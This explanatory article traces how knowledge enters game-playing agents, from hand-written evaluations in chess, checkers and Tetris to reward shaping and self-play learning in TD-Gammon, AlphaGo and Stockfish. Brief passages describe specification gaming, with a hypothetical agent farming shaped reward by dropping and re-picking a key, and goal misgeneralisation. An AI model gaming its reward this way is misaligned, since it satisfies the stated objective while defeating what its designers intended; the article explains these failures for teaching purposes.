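# Hand-written rules, shaped rewards and learned policies in game-playing agents

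## Where can a designer put knowledge into a game-playing agent?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that observes a game and chooses what to do next. Examples include chess engines, computer-controlled opponents in strategy games, and programs that steer a character through a maze. A designer can write the agent's behaviour by hand, as conditions and routines for the program to follow. Alternatively, the designer can write a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step, and let a learning algorithm search for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Some designers reward only the win and rely on a very large amount of practice for everything else.

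Every game-playing agent contains some human knowledge, because a person decided what it can observe, which actions it has and what counts as winning. The label "rules versus learning", which people often use for this subject, is therefore a little misleading. For any particular agent, it is useful to ask where the knowledge was put in. Answering that requires some vocabulary and a small game as an example.

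### The game as a decision problem

Picture two narrow rooms with a wall between them:

```
A  #  .
.  D  .
K  #  G
```

A is the agent, facing down the page. K is a key, D is a locked door, # is a wall, and the game ends when the agent reaches the goal square G. To pick up the key or unlock the door, the agent must stand next to it and face it. This is a smaller version of DoorKey, a standard test from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds. The agent has the five actions that *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) uses for DoorKey: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up the key, and unlock the door.

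The *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what can happen next. Here that means the agent's square and heading, where the key is, and whether the door is open. The agent takes an *action*, and the game produces a new state and a *reward*. A *policy* is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. The agent's job is to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

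$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state if the agent follows the policy.

The shortest solution of the little maze takes eight actions: forward, pick up, turn left, unlock, forward, forward, turn right, forward. Suppose the only reward is 1 for arriving, and γ is 0.9. The return from the start is then 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which is the starting state's value under a policy that always plays those eight actions. The same state has value 0 under a policy of spinning on the spot.

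*Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error from rewards. One of the simplest keeps a table with an estimated value V for every state, all zero to begin with, and adjusts one entry after each step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has just reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and α is a step size, say 0.5. The first time the agent reaches the goal, only the estimate for the state just before the goal changes, from 0 to 0.5. On a second success by the same route, that estimate rises to 0.75 and the estimate for the state before it rises to 0.225. Credit moves back one state per success, so the starting state's estimate stays at 0 until the eighth success. The agent usually picks the action that leads to the highest estimate, but occasionally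 picks a random one, because otherwise it would never discover anything better than its current habit.

Most games have too many states for a table of values, so a neural network estimates the values or outputs actions directly. Experience in one state then changes what the agent does in similar states. A policy whose parameters come from this kind of training is a *learned policy*.

### Scoring positions and looking ahead

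Many agents, especially in board games, also use an evaluation function and search to choose moves. An *evaluation function* scores a position without playing the game to the end. The textbook chess version counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the opponent's total, and adds smaller terms for factors such as king safety. In *search*, the program looks ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own next moves, and applies the evaluation function where it stops. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the best option for itself on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the worst one for it. Search needs an accurate model of the game, which is easy to supply for chess but much harder for most real-world situations.

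A value is the expected return under some policy. The term "evaluation function" is used more loosely for any score that is useful to a program, so a learned estimate of value can serve as one.

A learner in a two-player game, unlike one in the maze, also needs an opponent. *Self-play* means training an agent on games against itself or its earlier versions, which gives it an endless supply of games and an opponent that improves as it does.

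### The places where knowledge goes in

The most direct place is the moves themselves. A *rule-based agent* has a policy that people wrote by hand (some papers say "symbolic", "scripted" or "bot"). For the maze, three lines are enough:

```
if the door is open:      walk to the goal
else if holding the key:  walk to the door and unlock it
else:                     walk to the key and pick it up
```

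Much of the knowledge is in the order of the lines. There is more in the routine behind "walk to", which someone also has to write and which finds a path and turns the agent the right way.

A designer can score positions and let search find the moves instead of dictating them. For example, an evaluation might give 1 point for holding the key and 2 for an open door, and subtract 0.1 for each square of distance to the next target, which is first the key, then the door, then the goal. (Distance here means rows plus columns, ignoring walls.) Right after the agent picks up the key, the position scores 0.9. No single action raises that score, because turning towards the door doesn't change it. A program that looks two actions ahead finds "turn left, unlock", which scores 2.7. A little search can therefore make up for a gap in the evaluation, but not for a bad weight. Unlocking the door changes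 the next target from the door, one square away, to the goal, three squares away. If the penalty is more than 1 point per square, the open door scores worse than the locked one, and a program with a short lookahead will leave the door shut.

A designer can also put knowledge into the reward. A *sparse reward* comes only at rare events. DoorKey's usual reward is sparse, with nothing for picking up the key or opening the door. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that reaches the goal after t steps receives 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t_max is the step limit. With a limit of 100 steps, the eight-step solution earns 0.928 and reaching the goal on the last step earns 0.1. The difficulty is reaching the goal at all. An agent that chooses among its five actions at random plays the eight-step solution about once in 390,000 attempts. It reaches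 the goal by longer routes far more often than that in a maze this small, but the odds get worse as the rooms grow.

*Reward shaping* adds rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. St-Arnaud and colleagues give 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. They also add 0.01 for each square the agent moves towards its next target and subtract 0.01 for each square it moves away. The table compares the hand-written score, a sparse reward of 1 and this shaped reward along the shortest route, with the goal square as the final target.

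| Action | Hand-written score afterwards | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | −0.2 | | |
| forward | −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| pick up key | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| turn left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| unlock door | 2.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| forward | 2.8 | 0 | 0.01 |
| forward | 2.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| turn right | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| forward to goal | 3.0 | 1 | 1.01 |

The score and the shaped reward contain nearly the same human judgement about what counts as progress, but the program uses the evaluation function at every move it plays, whereas the reward changes the policy during training and is not used afterwards. With the learning rule above, the value of the state just before the pickup rises from 0 to 0.1 the first time the agent lifts the key, even if the agent has never seen the goal. Shaping can also lead to *specification gaming*, in which an agent scores well on the stated objective in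 a way the designer did not intend. If this agent had a "drop" action, for example, it might drop the key and pick it up repeatedly to collect the 0.2 each time. One restricted form, *potential-based shaping*, leaves the best policy unchanged by making every extra reward the discounted change in a score assigned to states.

The choice of input features is a less visible way to add knowledge than any of these. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe each square of the grid by three numbers, for the type of object, its colour and its state, so the network receives "locked door" directly as input. *The impact of intrinsic rewards* uses such encodings for its larger DoorKey grid and colour images for the smaller one, where the network has to learn what a door looks like. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent observes a five-by-five patch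 in front of it and, in the version with a key, whether it has already collected the key. Without that extra input, an agent standing at the door with no key in view might have the key or still need to find it. These situations call for opposite actions, and the agent would need a memory to tell them apart.

A designer can put knowledge into the action set in a similar way. In that same paper, the agent picks up the key by stepping onto its square, so there is no pickup action to discover. A designer can also temporarily withdraw actions, which is called action masking. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) does this in a larger MiniGrid task with six rooms and seven actions. On its way to a door, the agent may only turn or move forward, and once it is next to the door, it may only turn or operate the door.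 These masks remove most of the wrong moves but don't force the agent to make the right one.

A designer can also put knowledge into the training itself. One way is to record people solving the maze and train a network to predict what they did in each situation, which supplies the knowledge as data, so nobody has to put it into words. Another is to arrange the tasks in order of difficulty, which researchers call a curriculum. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) uses a sequence of MiniGrid tasks that includes an empty room, a maze of four rooms, DoorKey, and corridors where the key is hidden in another room. An agent that can already cross a room is much more likely to come across the key. The designer still has to make a choice about features, because the input must stay the same size from task to task for one network to work on all of them.

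### Who wrote the policy, and what form it takes

A designer can put knowledge into an agent in so many places that "rules versus learning" is better thought of as a spectrum. If training adjusts the three numbers in the hand-written evaluation while the designer's terms stay fixed, the agent is partly learned. It is also partly learned if the designer keeps the three rules for choosing a target but trains a network to do the walking. If a network replaces the rules and the designer shapes its reward, most of the same knowledge is still there, but it affects the moves only through training. Even without shaping, the designer has still supplied the features, the actions and the definition of success.

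The debate also tends to merge the question of who wrote the policy (a person, a training algorithm, a search procedure or a language model) with the separate question of what form it takes (a readable program or a set of network weights). People usually write programs and training usually produces weights, but neither pairing is necessary. A person can write the three rules above as a tiny network by setting its weights by hand. The network has two inputs, "holding the key" and "door open", each 0 or 1. Its three outputs are twice the second input for "go to the goal", the first input for "go to the door", and a constant 0.5 for "go to the key". The agent goes to the target with the highest output, which matches the rules in every case. Similarly, a search procedure or a language model can write a readable program. A policy in that form is a *programmatic policy*, whoever wrote it.

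Potteiger and colleagues thoroughly mix hand-written and learned parts. They start with a behaviour tree, a readable kind of policy in which conditions and actions hang from branching nodes, and each node returns success, failure or "still running" to the one above. The tree assigns rewards and action masks, and a network chooses the moves. People wrote the template, the language model ChatGPT-5 fills in the subtasks, conditions and masks, a logic solver checks the conditions, and reinforcement learning produces the policy. Calling the result "learned" is correct but omits what the people, the language model and the solver contributed. The distinction between who wrote a policy and what form it takes also matters when interpreting evidence. If a hand-written program beats a network on new levels, the reason may be that its author understood the game, or that short programs have little room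 for odd special cases. A comparison that changes both author and form can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Specification and generalisation

One standard for all of these agents is *specification*, which means saying what one wants. Designers can test a specification by imagining that the program does exactly what they wrote, or that the learner finds the policy with the highest possible return, and asking whether they would be content with the result. In a rule-based agent, the specification is the behaviour itself, so mistakes in it are wrong or missing cases. In a learning agent, the specification is the reward, and a mistake in it can go unnoticed until training finds a policy that exploits it.

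*Generalisation* is behaving well in situations where nobody trained or tested the agent. The simplest measure compares the average return on the training levels with the average on fresh ones. A memorised list of eight actions always solves the maze above but almost never solves another. MiniGrid generates its levels by program, and *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes the collection as a test of generalisation. In the DoorKey version used by *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), the wall, door, key, agent and goal all change place at random between rounds. The three rules still work there, as long as the path-finding does. They would fail if the key were in another room, because the MiniGrid agent in *World Model Agents* observes only a seven-by-seven patch in front of it, and the rule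 "walk to the key" doesn't specify what to do when no key is in view.

A policy can also fail on new levels even when the reward was specified correctly. St-Arnaud and colleagues fix the goal square in the bottom-right corner of the grid. On every such level, "go to the goal square" and "go to the bottom-right corner" earn the same return, so the reward does not determine which one a network learns. If a later level puts the goal elsewhere, an agent that learned the second policy will fetch the key, open the door and walk efficiently to an empty corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

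## How did learned judgement replace hand-written judgement in board games?

The rules of a board game define winning, so the designer can easily state the goal. But a program can almost never calculate to the end of the game, so it has to judge unfinished positions using an evaluation function. Between 1950 and 2023, designers moved from writing this function by hand to training it, one part at a time.

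### Shannon's formula and Samuel's checkers player

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a complete calculation from the opening position would run through about 10¹²⁰ continuations. He proposed looking a few moves ahead instead and scoring whatever came up:

$$\text{score} = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

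Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K stands for kings, and the next five letters stand for queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, weighted by their textbook values. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and M is the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 ensures that checkmate outweighs everything else combined.

Each weight sets the value of a feature in pawns. If White is a pawn ahead but has one more isolated pawn and five fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, a level position. That score may be wrong, since Shannon admitted that the 0.5 and the 0.1 were his own rough estimates. He thought that experiments should settle the values. He also pointed out that the formula is useless halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is a queen ahead for a single move, so the search has to continue until the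 position is quiet. He believed a program could change its own weights based on its results, but he knew of no practical method.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that scored positions with a weighted sum much like Shannon's. He wrote 38 terms for it, such as mobility and control of the centre. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. It set the terms' weights, including their signs, by playing against a copy of itself. Samuel called the learning player Alpha and the copy, whose weights stayed fixed during a game, Beta.

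After each of its moves, Alpha compared the score it had given the earlier position with one obtained by looking ahead from the current position. The second score was more trustworthy, because a score from further into the game depends less on the quality of the evaluation. If the second score was higher, the terms that had counted in the earlier position's favour probably deserved more weight and the terms against it less. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of the difference between the two scores, and it set the weights from those correlations. A term that repeatedly had the lowest correlation went to the back of the reserve list, and the term at the front replaced it. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in the hope that its weights would start improving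 again.

Samuel kept the piece-count term fixed during learning. He noted that reversing its sign would produce a program that got better and better at give-away checkers. Fixing the term also prevented the program from settling on a constant score, which would satisfy the learning rule perfectly because the rule only pushes successive scores towards agreement. Samuel's example of such a useless term was a count of the squares on the board. The fixed piece count therefore specified the program's goal, and the program learned its other preferences.

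In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. By the end of this series the program was already a better-than-average player, good in the middle game but weak in the opening, and it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel then slowed the replacement of terms and made the corrections less drastic after apparent gains, which often came from an opponent's bad play. In the next series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, but a programming error stopped Beta from updating for part of it, so the two scores were not strictly comparable.

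In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that learning the weights had soon reached a plateau, which he attributed to the list of terms. He had found no way for the program to invent terms of its own. He had consulted some of the best checkers players in the world, but they could not put what they knew into words, let alone words a programmer could use. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail and drew one hurried game over the board.

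### Hand tuning at its best

For the next three decades, people chose both the terms and the weights by hand in most of the strongest programs. One example is Chinook, a checkers program that a team at the University of Alberta began in 1989. Its evaluation was a sum of about two dozen major components, and it also used deep search, a library of openings and a database of solved endings. In 1992 it lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Tinsley had lost only five games in the previous 42 years. In the 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws, and Chinook took the title.

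To prepare for that rematch, the team tested every component of the hand-written evaluation and found glaring errors, some of which could have lost a game. Such errors can stay hidden for years because a search discards most of the positions it scores, so a wrong score is noticeable only when it affects the move the program chooses. The most common tactical error involved giving up one checker to jump two. One instance of this pattern was easy to code, but covering every instance meant looking at 28 of the 32 playing squares, with so many exceptions that the programmers gave up on rules. Instead, they reduced the pattern to eight million abstract cases, used a search to decide each one, and stored the answers in a table.

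The Chinook team also tried to tune the weights automatically, but for years kept returning to the hand-set ones. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, a 1990 attempt to use a method from the chess program Deep Thought also failed to match them. *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program* (Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila, 2001) then compared Chinook's weights, which had taken five years to tune, with weights from temporal-difference learning, a relative of Samuel's method. The learned weights performed about as well as the hand-set ones, which suggested that the algorithm could replace years of skilled tuning, although people had still chosen the features that the weights applied to.

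Chess engines went through the same tuning process. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004) describes how programmers adjusted weights by hand over many years, then played large numbers of games to test whether a change had helped. As early as 1987, the Deep Thought team tried a shortcut by fitting weights to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. The team found that this objective was slightly wrong, because an engine that chose the grandmaster's move more often did not necessarily play better.

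Deep Thought grew into IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with two wins, three draws and a loss. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine's evaluation had about 8,000 features, the great majority of them created and tuned by hand. The match was strong evidence for combining hand-written judgement with very fast search, but it doesn't show how good the judgement was by itself, because a deep search corrects many of an evaluation's mistakes.

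### Temporal-difference learning

The learning rule for the two-room maze moved the value of one state towards the value of the next. Temporal-difference learning is the general name for this idea. Sutton (1988), who set out the general theory, identified Samuel's checkers player as its earliest and best-known use. When a game has too many positions for a table, the correction goes to the weights of the evaluation function instead. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used this version:

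$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Y_t is the program's estimate of the outcome at step t, w are the weights, and α is the step size. The bracket is the temporal difference, the change in the estimate from one position to the next. The gradient ∇Y_k measures how strongly each weight affected the estimate at step k, so the weights that affected it most are corrected most. λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far back the correction reaches. When λ is 0, the correction applies only to the latest estimate, and when λ is 1, it also applies in full to every earlier estimate in the game.

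Suppose a toy backgammon program estimates White's chance of winning as 0.5, plus 0.10 for each point White blocks, minus 0.05 for each checker White leaves exposed. White starts with a decent position, improves it slightly, and then has to break up the blockade after an awkward roll. The table gives the three positions and their estimates before and after one update with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.02.

| Position | Points blocked | Checkers exposed | Estimate before | Estimate after |
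|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The temporal difference between positions 2 and 3 is 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of counts, which is (2, 1) for position 2. Position 1 adds half of (2, 2), for a total of (3, 2). Multiplying by 0.02 and by −0.25 gives changes of −0.015 and −0.010, so a blocked point now adds 0.085 to the estimate and an exposed checker subtracts 0.060. The program now gives lower estimates for positions like the first two. Because all positions share the same weights, it also gives a lower estimate for position 3, which nothing had yet shown to be wrong. Shared weights let the program apply what it learns to positions it has never met, but they also mean that every correction changes estimates for other positions.

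When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate. If White loses immediately after position 3, the final difference is 0 − 0.38. The result provides real information, which removes the problem that Samuel solved with his fixed piece count. If an evaluation gave every position the same value, its estimates would match throughout the game but be wrong at the end.

### Three backgammon programs

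Backgammon suited the method because programs cannot search far ahead and have to rely on judgement. There are 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so each extra half-move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions to examine by several hundred. Tesauro had already built a backgammon program, Neurogammon, by training a neural network on recorded expert games. Its inputs were the number of checkers at each location and a set of hand-made features for expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade.

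Tesauro trained TD-Gammon without expert games. The network started with random weights and played both sides, scoring every position it could legally reach and choosing the best. Temporal-difference learning adjusted the weights as the games went on. The early play was very poor, and some games lasted thousands of moves, but within a few thousand games the network was hitting exposed checkers and protecting its own. The first version had only the raw board as input, and Tesauro later added Neurogammon's features.

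| Program | Input | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon | Board and hand-made features | Expert games | Strong intermediate level; won the 1989 Computer Olympiad |
| Self-play network | Board only | 200,000 games | About equal to Neurogammon |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | Board and hand-made features | 300,000 games | Lost 13 points in 51 games against world-class players |
| TD-Gammon 2.0 | Same | 800,000 games | Lost 7 points in 38 games, with a two-step search |
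| TD-Gammon 2.1 | Same | 1.5 million games | Lost 1 point in 40 games, with a two-step search |

Neurogammon and TD-Gammon 1.0 had the same hand-made features, so most of the large gap between them comes from replacing expert examples with self-play. The raw-board network matched Neurogammon without either the features or the expert examples. When Tesauro examined its internal weights, he found patterns that roughly matched features a human designer might have written. Samuel had been unable to get his checkers program to produce such features. Adding hand-made features still helped the self-play network, which rose from intermediate level to a standard that could win regional tournaments, although the later network was also larger and had played more games. In backgammon around 1992, the best approach was to have people suggest features and let the network learn their value through self-play.

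TD-Gammon lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games, but in a game of dice that is too small a sample to show that they were equally good. The expert analysis is better evidence of the program's strength. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, nearly every strong player for 30 years had moved a checker to the five point and risked a hit. A program that imitated experts would have copied this move, but TD-Gammon rated splitting the two back checkers higher. Players tried the split in tournaments, it worked, and by 1995 the old move had almost vanished.

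TD-Gammon chose moves well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, an error that should have been far too large for master play. Tesauro argued that the positions available in one turn are so similar that the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and still ranks them correctly. He also thought the dice had helped a great deal, because they push self-play into varied positions and guarantee that even random play reaches an end. In checkers and Go, which have no dice, researchers had seen programs settle into bad strategies that worked only against themselves. TD-Gammon was weak in technical endings, where calculation matters more than judgement, and in doubling the stakes, which a hand-written formula from the 1970s handled.

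### Go, and the removal of the human games

Chess researchers had some success with the same approach. Gomboc and colleagues describe KnightCap, a program that started with sensible piece values and rose from beginner to strong master by learning its weights in online games against people. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski explain in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* that Go was much harder because it has too many moves for the search methods of chess, and because stones affect each other across the whole board, which makes positions extremely hard to evaluate. Conventional Go programs needed enormous amounts of hand-coded knowledge and remained weak. The networks that Schraudolph and colleagues trained by temporal differences gave encouraging results but were nowhere near professional level.

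The first big improvement came in 2006, when Go programs such as Crazy Stone began to judge a position by finishing the game many times with fast, partly random moves and counting the wins. This replaced the evaluation function. The programs ran more of these playouts on moves that were winning more often, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat a professional, but with a four-stone head start.

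DeepMind's AlphaGo added learned judgement to this search. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, then improved it by self-play. They also trained a separate value network to predict the winner from a position. During a game, the policy network proposed moves for the search to examine. For each position the search reached, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

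When the team trained the value network on whole human games, the network partly memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so the network could recall a game's outcome instead of evaluating the position. Its error was about twice as large on new games as on its training games. The team solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and training on a single position from each.

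AlphaGo still contained a good deal of Go knowledge. Its inputs included hand-made features, such as whether a move would win a "ladder", a long forced chase across the board. Its playouts used hand-designed local patterns, and it had first learned to pick sensible moves by training on human games.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, took all of this out. AlphaGo Zero saw only the stones, including their recent history, and whose turn it was. It began with random weights and used no playouts. One network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v, and its training minimised

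$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the final result of the game, 1 or −1, and the first term pulls the value towards it. π is the proportion of the search devoted to each move, so the second term trains the network to predict without searching the moves that the search favoured only after about 1,600 simulated continuations. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. As the network's predictions improve, so does the search that starts from them, which provides a better target for the next round of training. The value is trained on the result of the game, whereas TD-Gammon's was trained on the next estimate.

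The same paper reports a controlled test of learning from human examples, in which the team trained an identical network on expert games. That network predicted professional moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training. The Deep Thought team had also found, thirty years earlier, that agreeing with experts is not the same as playing well.

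*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method beyond Go using one algorithm for all three games. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between kingside and queenside, so AlphaZero didn't use it, even in Go.

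| Program | Human input it dropped | Human input that stayed | Match results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Hand-written evaluation | Expert games, Go features, playout patterns, board symmetry, search, rules | 5–0 against Fan Hui (2015); 4–1 against Lee Sedol (2016) |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games, Go features, playouts | Board symmetry, search, rules | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee; 89–11 against its successor, AlphaGo Master |
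| AlphaZero | Board symmetry | Search, rules, a board-shaped input | Chess: 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish 8; Go: won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

"Without human knowledge" fairly describes AlphaGo Zero's Go strategy, but describes the whole system less accurately. The program's search used the rules of Go as a perfect simulator, so it could try any line of play and know exactly what position would result. The rules also determined an unarguable final score for every game. People had designed the search that produced the improved training targets. AlphaZero also used a lot of computing in place of human knowledge. DeepMind generated its training games on 5,000 specialised processors.

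In the chess match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero clearly got far more out of each one. The result still needs careful interpretation because AlphaZero ran on chips made for neural networks while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, and there is no uncontroversial way to decide when two such machines are equally powerful.

### Stockfish keeps its search and replaces its judgement

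In 2018, the open-source chess engine Stockfish was the best example of the older tradition, with a hand-written evaluation full of terms that Shannon would have recognised. A network like AlphaZero's would have slowed its search by a factor of hundreds or more, so its developers needed one fast enough to run on an ordinary processor at every position.

Yu Nasu invented a neural network for shogi in 2018 called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". In the original chess version, each input records whether a side's king is on a particular square while a particular piece is on another. Each side has 41,024 of these inputs, but only about 30 are on at once, and an ordinary move switches one off and another on. The program therefore keeps the totals from the large first layer and updates them with one subtraction and one addition for each of its 256 units. It recomputes the remaining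 layers in full, but they are tiny.

The developers added the network in August 2020 and released it in Stockfish 12 the next month. In matches against the previous version, Stockfish 12 won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. The first networks still depended on human judgement, because they learned to predict the scores that Stockfish itself assigned after a search of moderate depth, and those scores rested on the hand-written evaluation. Later networks learned largely from positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, so much of their judgement comes indirectly from self-play.

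For three years, Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation for lopsided positions, where its speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers removed it in July 2023. They estimated that it made up about a quarter of the engine's code and added roughly 2 points on the Elo rating scale, which corresponds to scoring 50.3% instead of 50%. Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without it.

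The search still uses many hand-written rules based on human knowledge of chess. One rule, null-move pruning, tests a position by letting the side to move pass. If that side is still doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine abandons the line, on the assumption that a real move would be even better. This assumption fails in some endgames, where any move makes things worse, so programmers add exceptions. Another rule searches less deeply the moves that come late in the engine's ordering. People write these rules, but they now judge them by test games instead of argument. A system called Fishtest, which runs on volunteers' computers, plays the changed engine against the unchanged one until the result is statistically clear, often for tens of thousands of games. An automatic procedure also uses test games to tune many of the numerical constants.

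AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero leave more of the judgement to training, because their networks also guide which moves to search. Even so, Stockfish won every season of the Top Chess Engine Championship from mid-2020 to 2024, and it beat Leela Chess Zero in most of the finals.

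## Where did hand-written rules keep winning, and what ended their lead?

TD-Gammon played close to world-class backgammon by the mid-1990s, but in several other games hand-written programs kept beating learning agents for years. The best-documented cases are the puzzle game Tetris, real-time strategy games and the dungeon game NetHack. Those leads have since ended. Automatic methods overtook the best hand-tuned Tetris controller in 2009, a trained agent won the microRTS strategy competition in 2023, and a language model won NetHack in 2026.

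### Tetris and the choice of features

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid 10 squares wide and 20 high. The player turns each piece and chooses where it lands. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the next piece has no room. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) points out that every game ends eventually, because some sequences of pieces defeat any player. Researchers therefore compare programs by the average number of rows, or lines, each clears per game.

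Most Tetris programs list the legal placements of the falling piece, typically about 17, score the board each would leave, and play the highest-scoring one. The score is a weighted sum of features, as in Shannon's chess formula, and the search is one move deep.

In 1996, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used reinforcement learning to set the weights of two features: the number of holes (empty squares with a full square somewhere above them) and the height of the tallest column. Their program cleared about 30 lines on a slightly shorter grid. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added the height of every column and the differences between neighbouring columns, for 21 features in all, and cleared 2,800 lines. Over the next decade, other researchers used quite different learning algorithms on the same 21 features and cleared between about 4,000 and 7,000 lines.

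Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average Tetris player, chose six features and set their weights by trial and error:

$$\text{score} = -4\,(\text{holes}) - (\text{wells}) - (\text{row transitions}) - (\text{column transitions}) - (\text{landing height}) + (\text{eroded cells})$$

A transition is a change between a full and an empty square along a row or column. A well is a gap open at the top with full squares on both sides. Its penalty grows quickly with depth, so a well three squares deep counts as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The eroded cells value is the number of lines a piece clears multiplied by the number of its own squares in those lines. This formula cleared 660,000 lines on average, about a hundred times the best of those early learning results. It was also played under a stricter rule for ending the game, so its real advantage was larger.

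The 21 older features could not distinguish some boards from clearly worse ones. For example, a stack five rows deep might be full except for an open column at one edge and three holes, none in the top or bottom row. If the holes are side by side in one row, filling the open column completes the other four rows. If they lie diagonally across three rows, it completes only two. The second board is clearly worse, but all 21 features have the same values on both, so no weights or learning algorithm could make the program prefer the first. Dellacherie's formula scores the first board 4 points higher because the adjacent holes cause only two row transitions, while the diagonal ones cause six.

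The methods that overtook Dellacherie kept his features and automated the choice of weights:

| Year | How the weights were set | Features | Lines cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Reinforcement learning (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis) | 21 older features | 2,800 |
| 2003 (reported) | By hand (Dellacherie) | Dellacherie's six | 660,000 |
| 2009 | Cross-entropy method (Thiery and Scherrer) | Dellacherie's plus two or three | 35 million |
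| 2009 | Evolutionary search (Boumaza) | Dellacherie's plus two | 35 million |
| 2013 | Reinforcement learning (Gabillon and colleagues) | Dellacherie's plus three | 51 million |

The cross-entropy method draws many sets of weights at random, plays games with each, keeps the best sets and draws the next batch around them. Thiery and Scherrer's new features included the number of rows that contain a hole, which distinguishes the two boards above. Boumaza used a different search procedure on almost the same features, got the same score and found weights very close to Dellacherie's. The 2013 result was the first from reinforcement learning to compete with these searches. Its training positions came from games played by Thiery and Scherrer's controller.

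In 2016, Şimşek and colleagues showed that the exact weights matter little when the features are good. They discarded a placement if another was at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. This test requires knowing only whether each feature is good or bad, and it cut the typical 17 options to 3. A stronger test that also uses the features' order of importance typically left 1.

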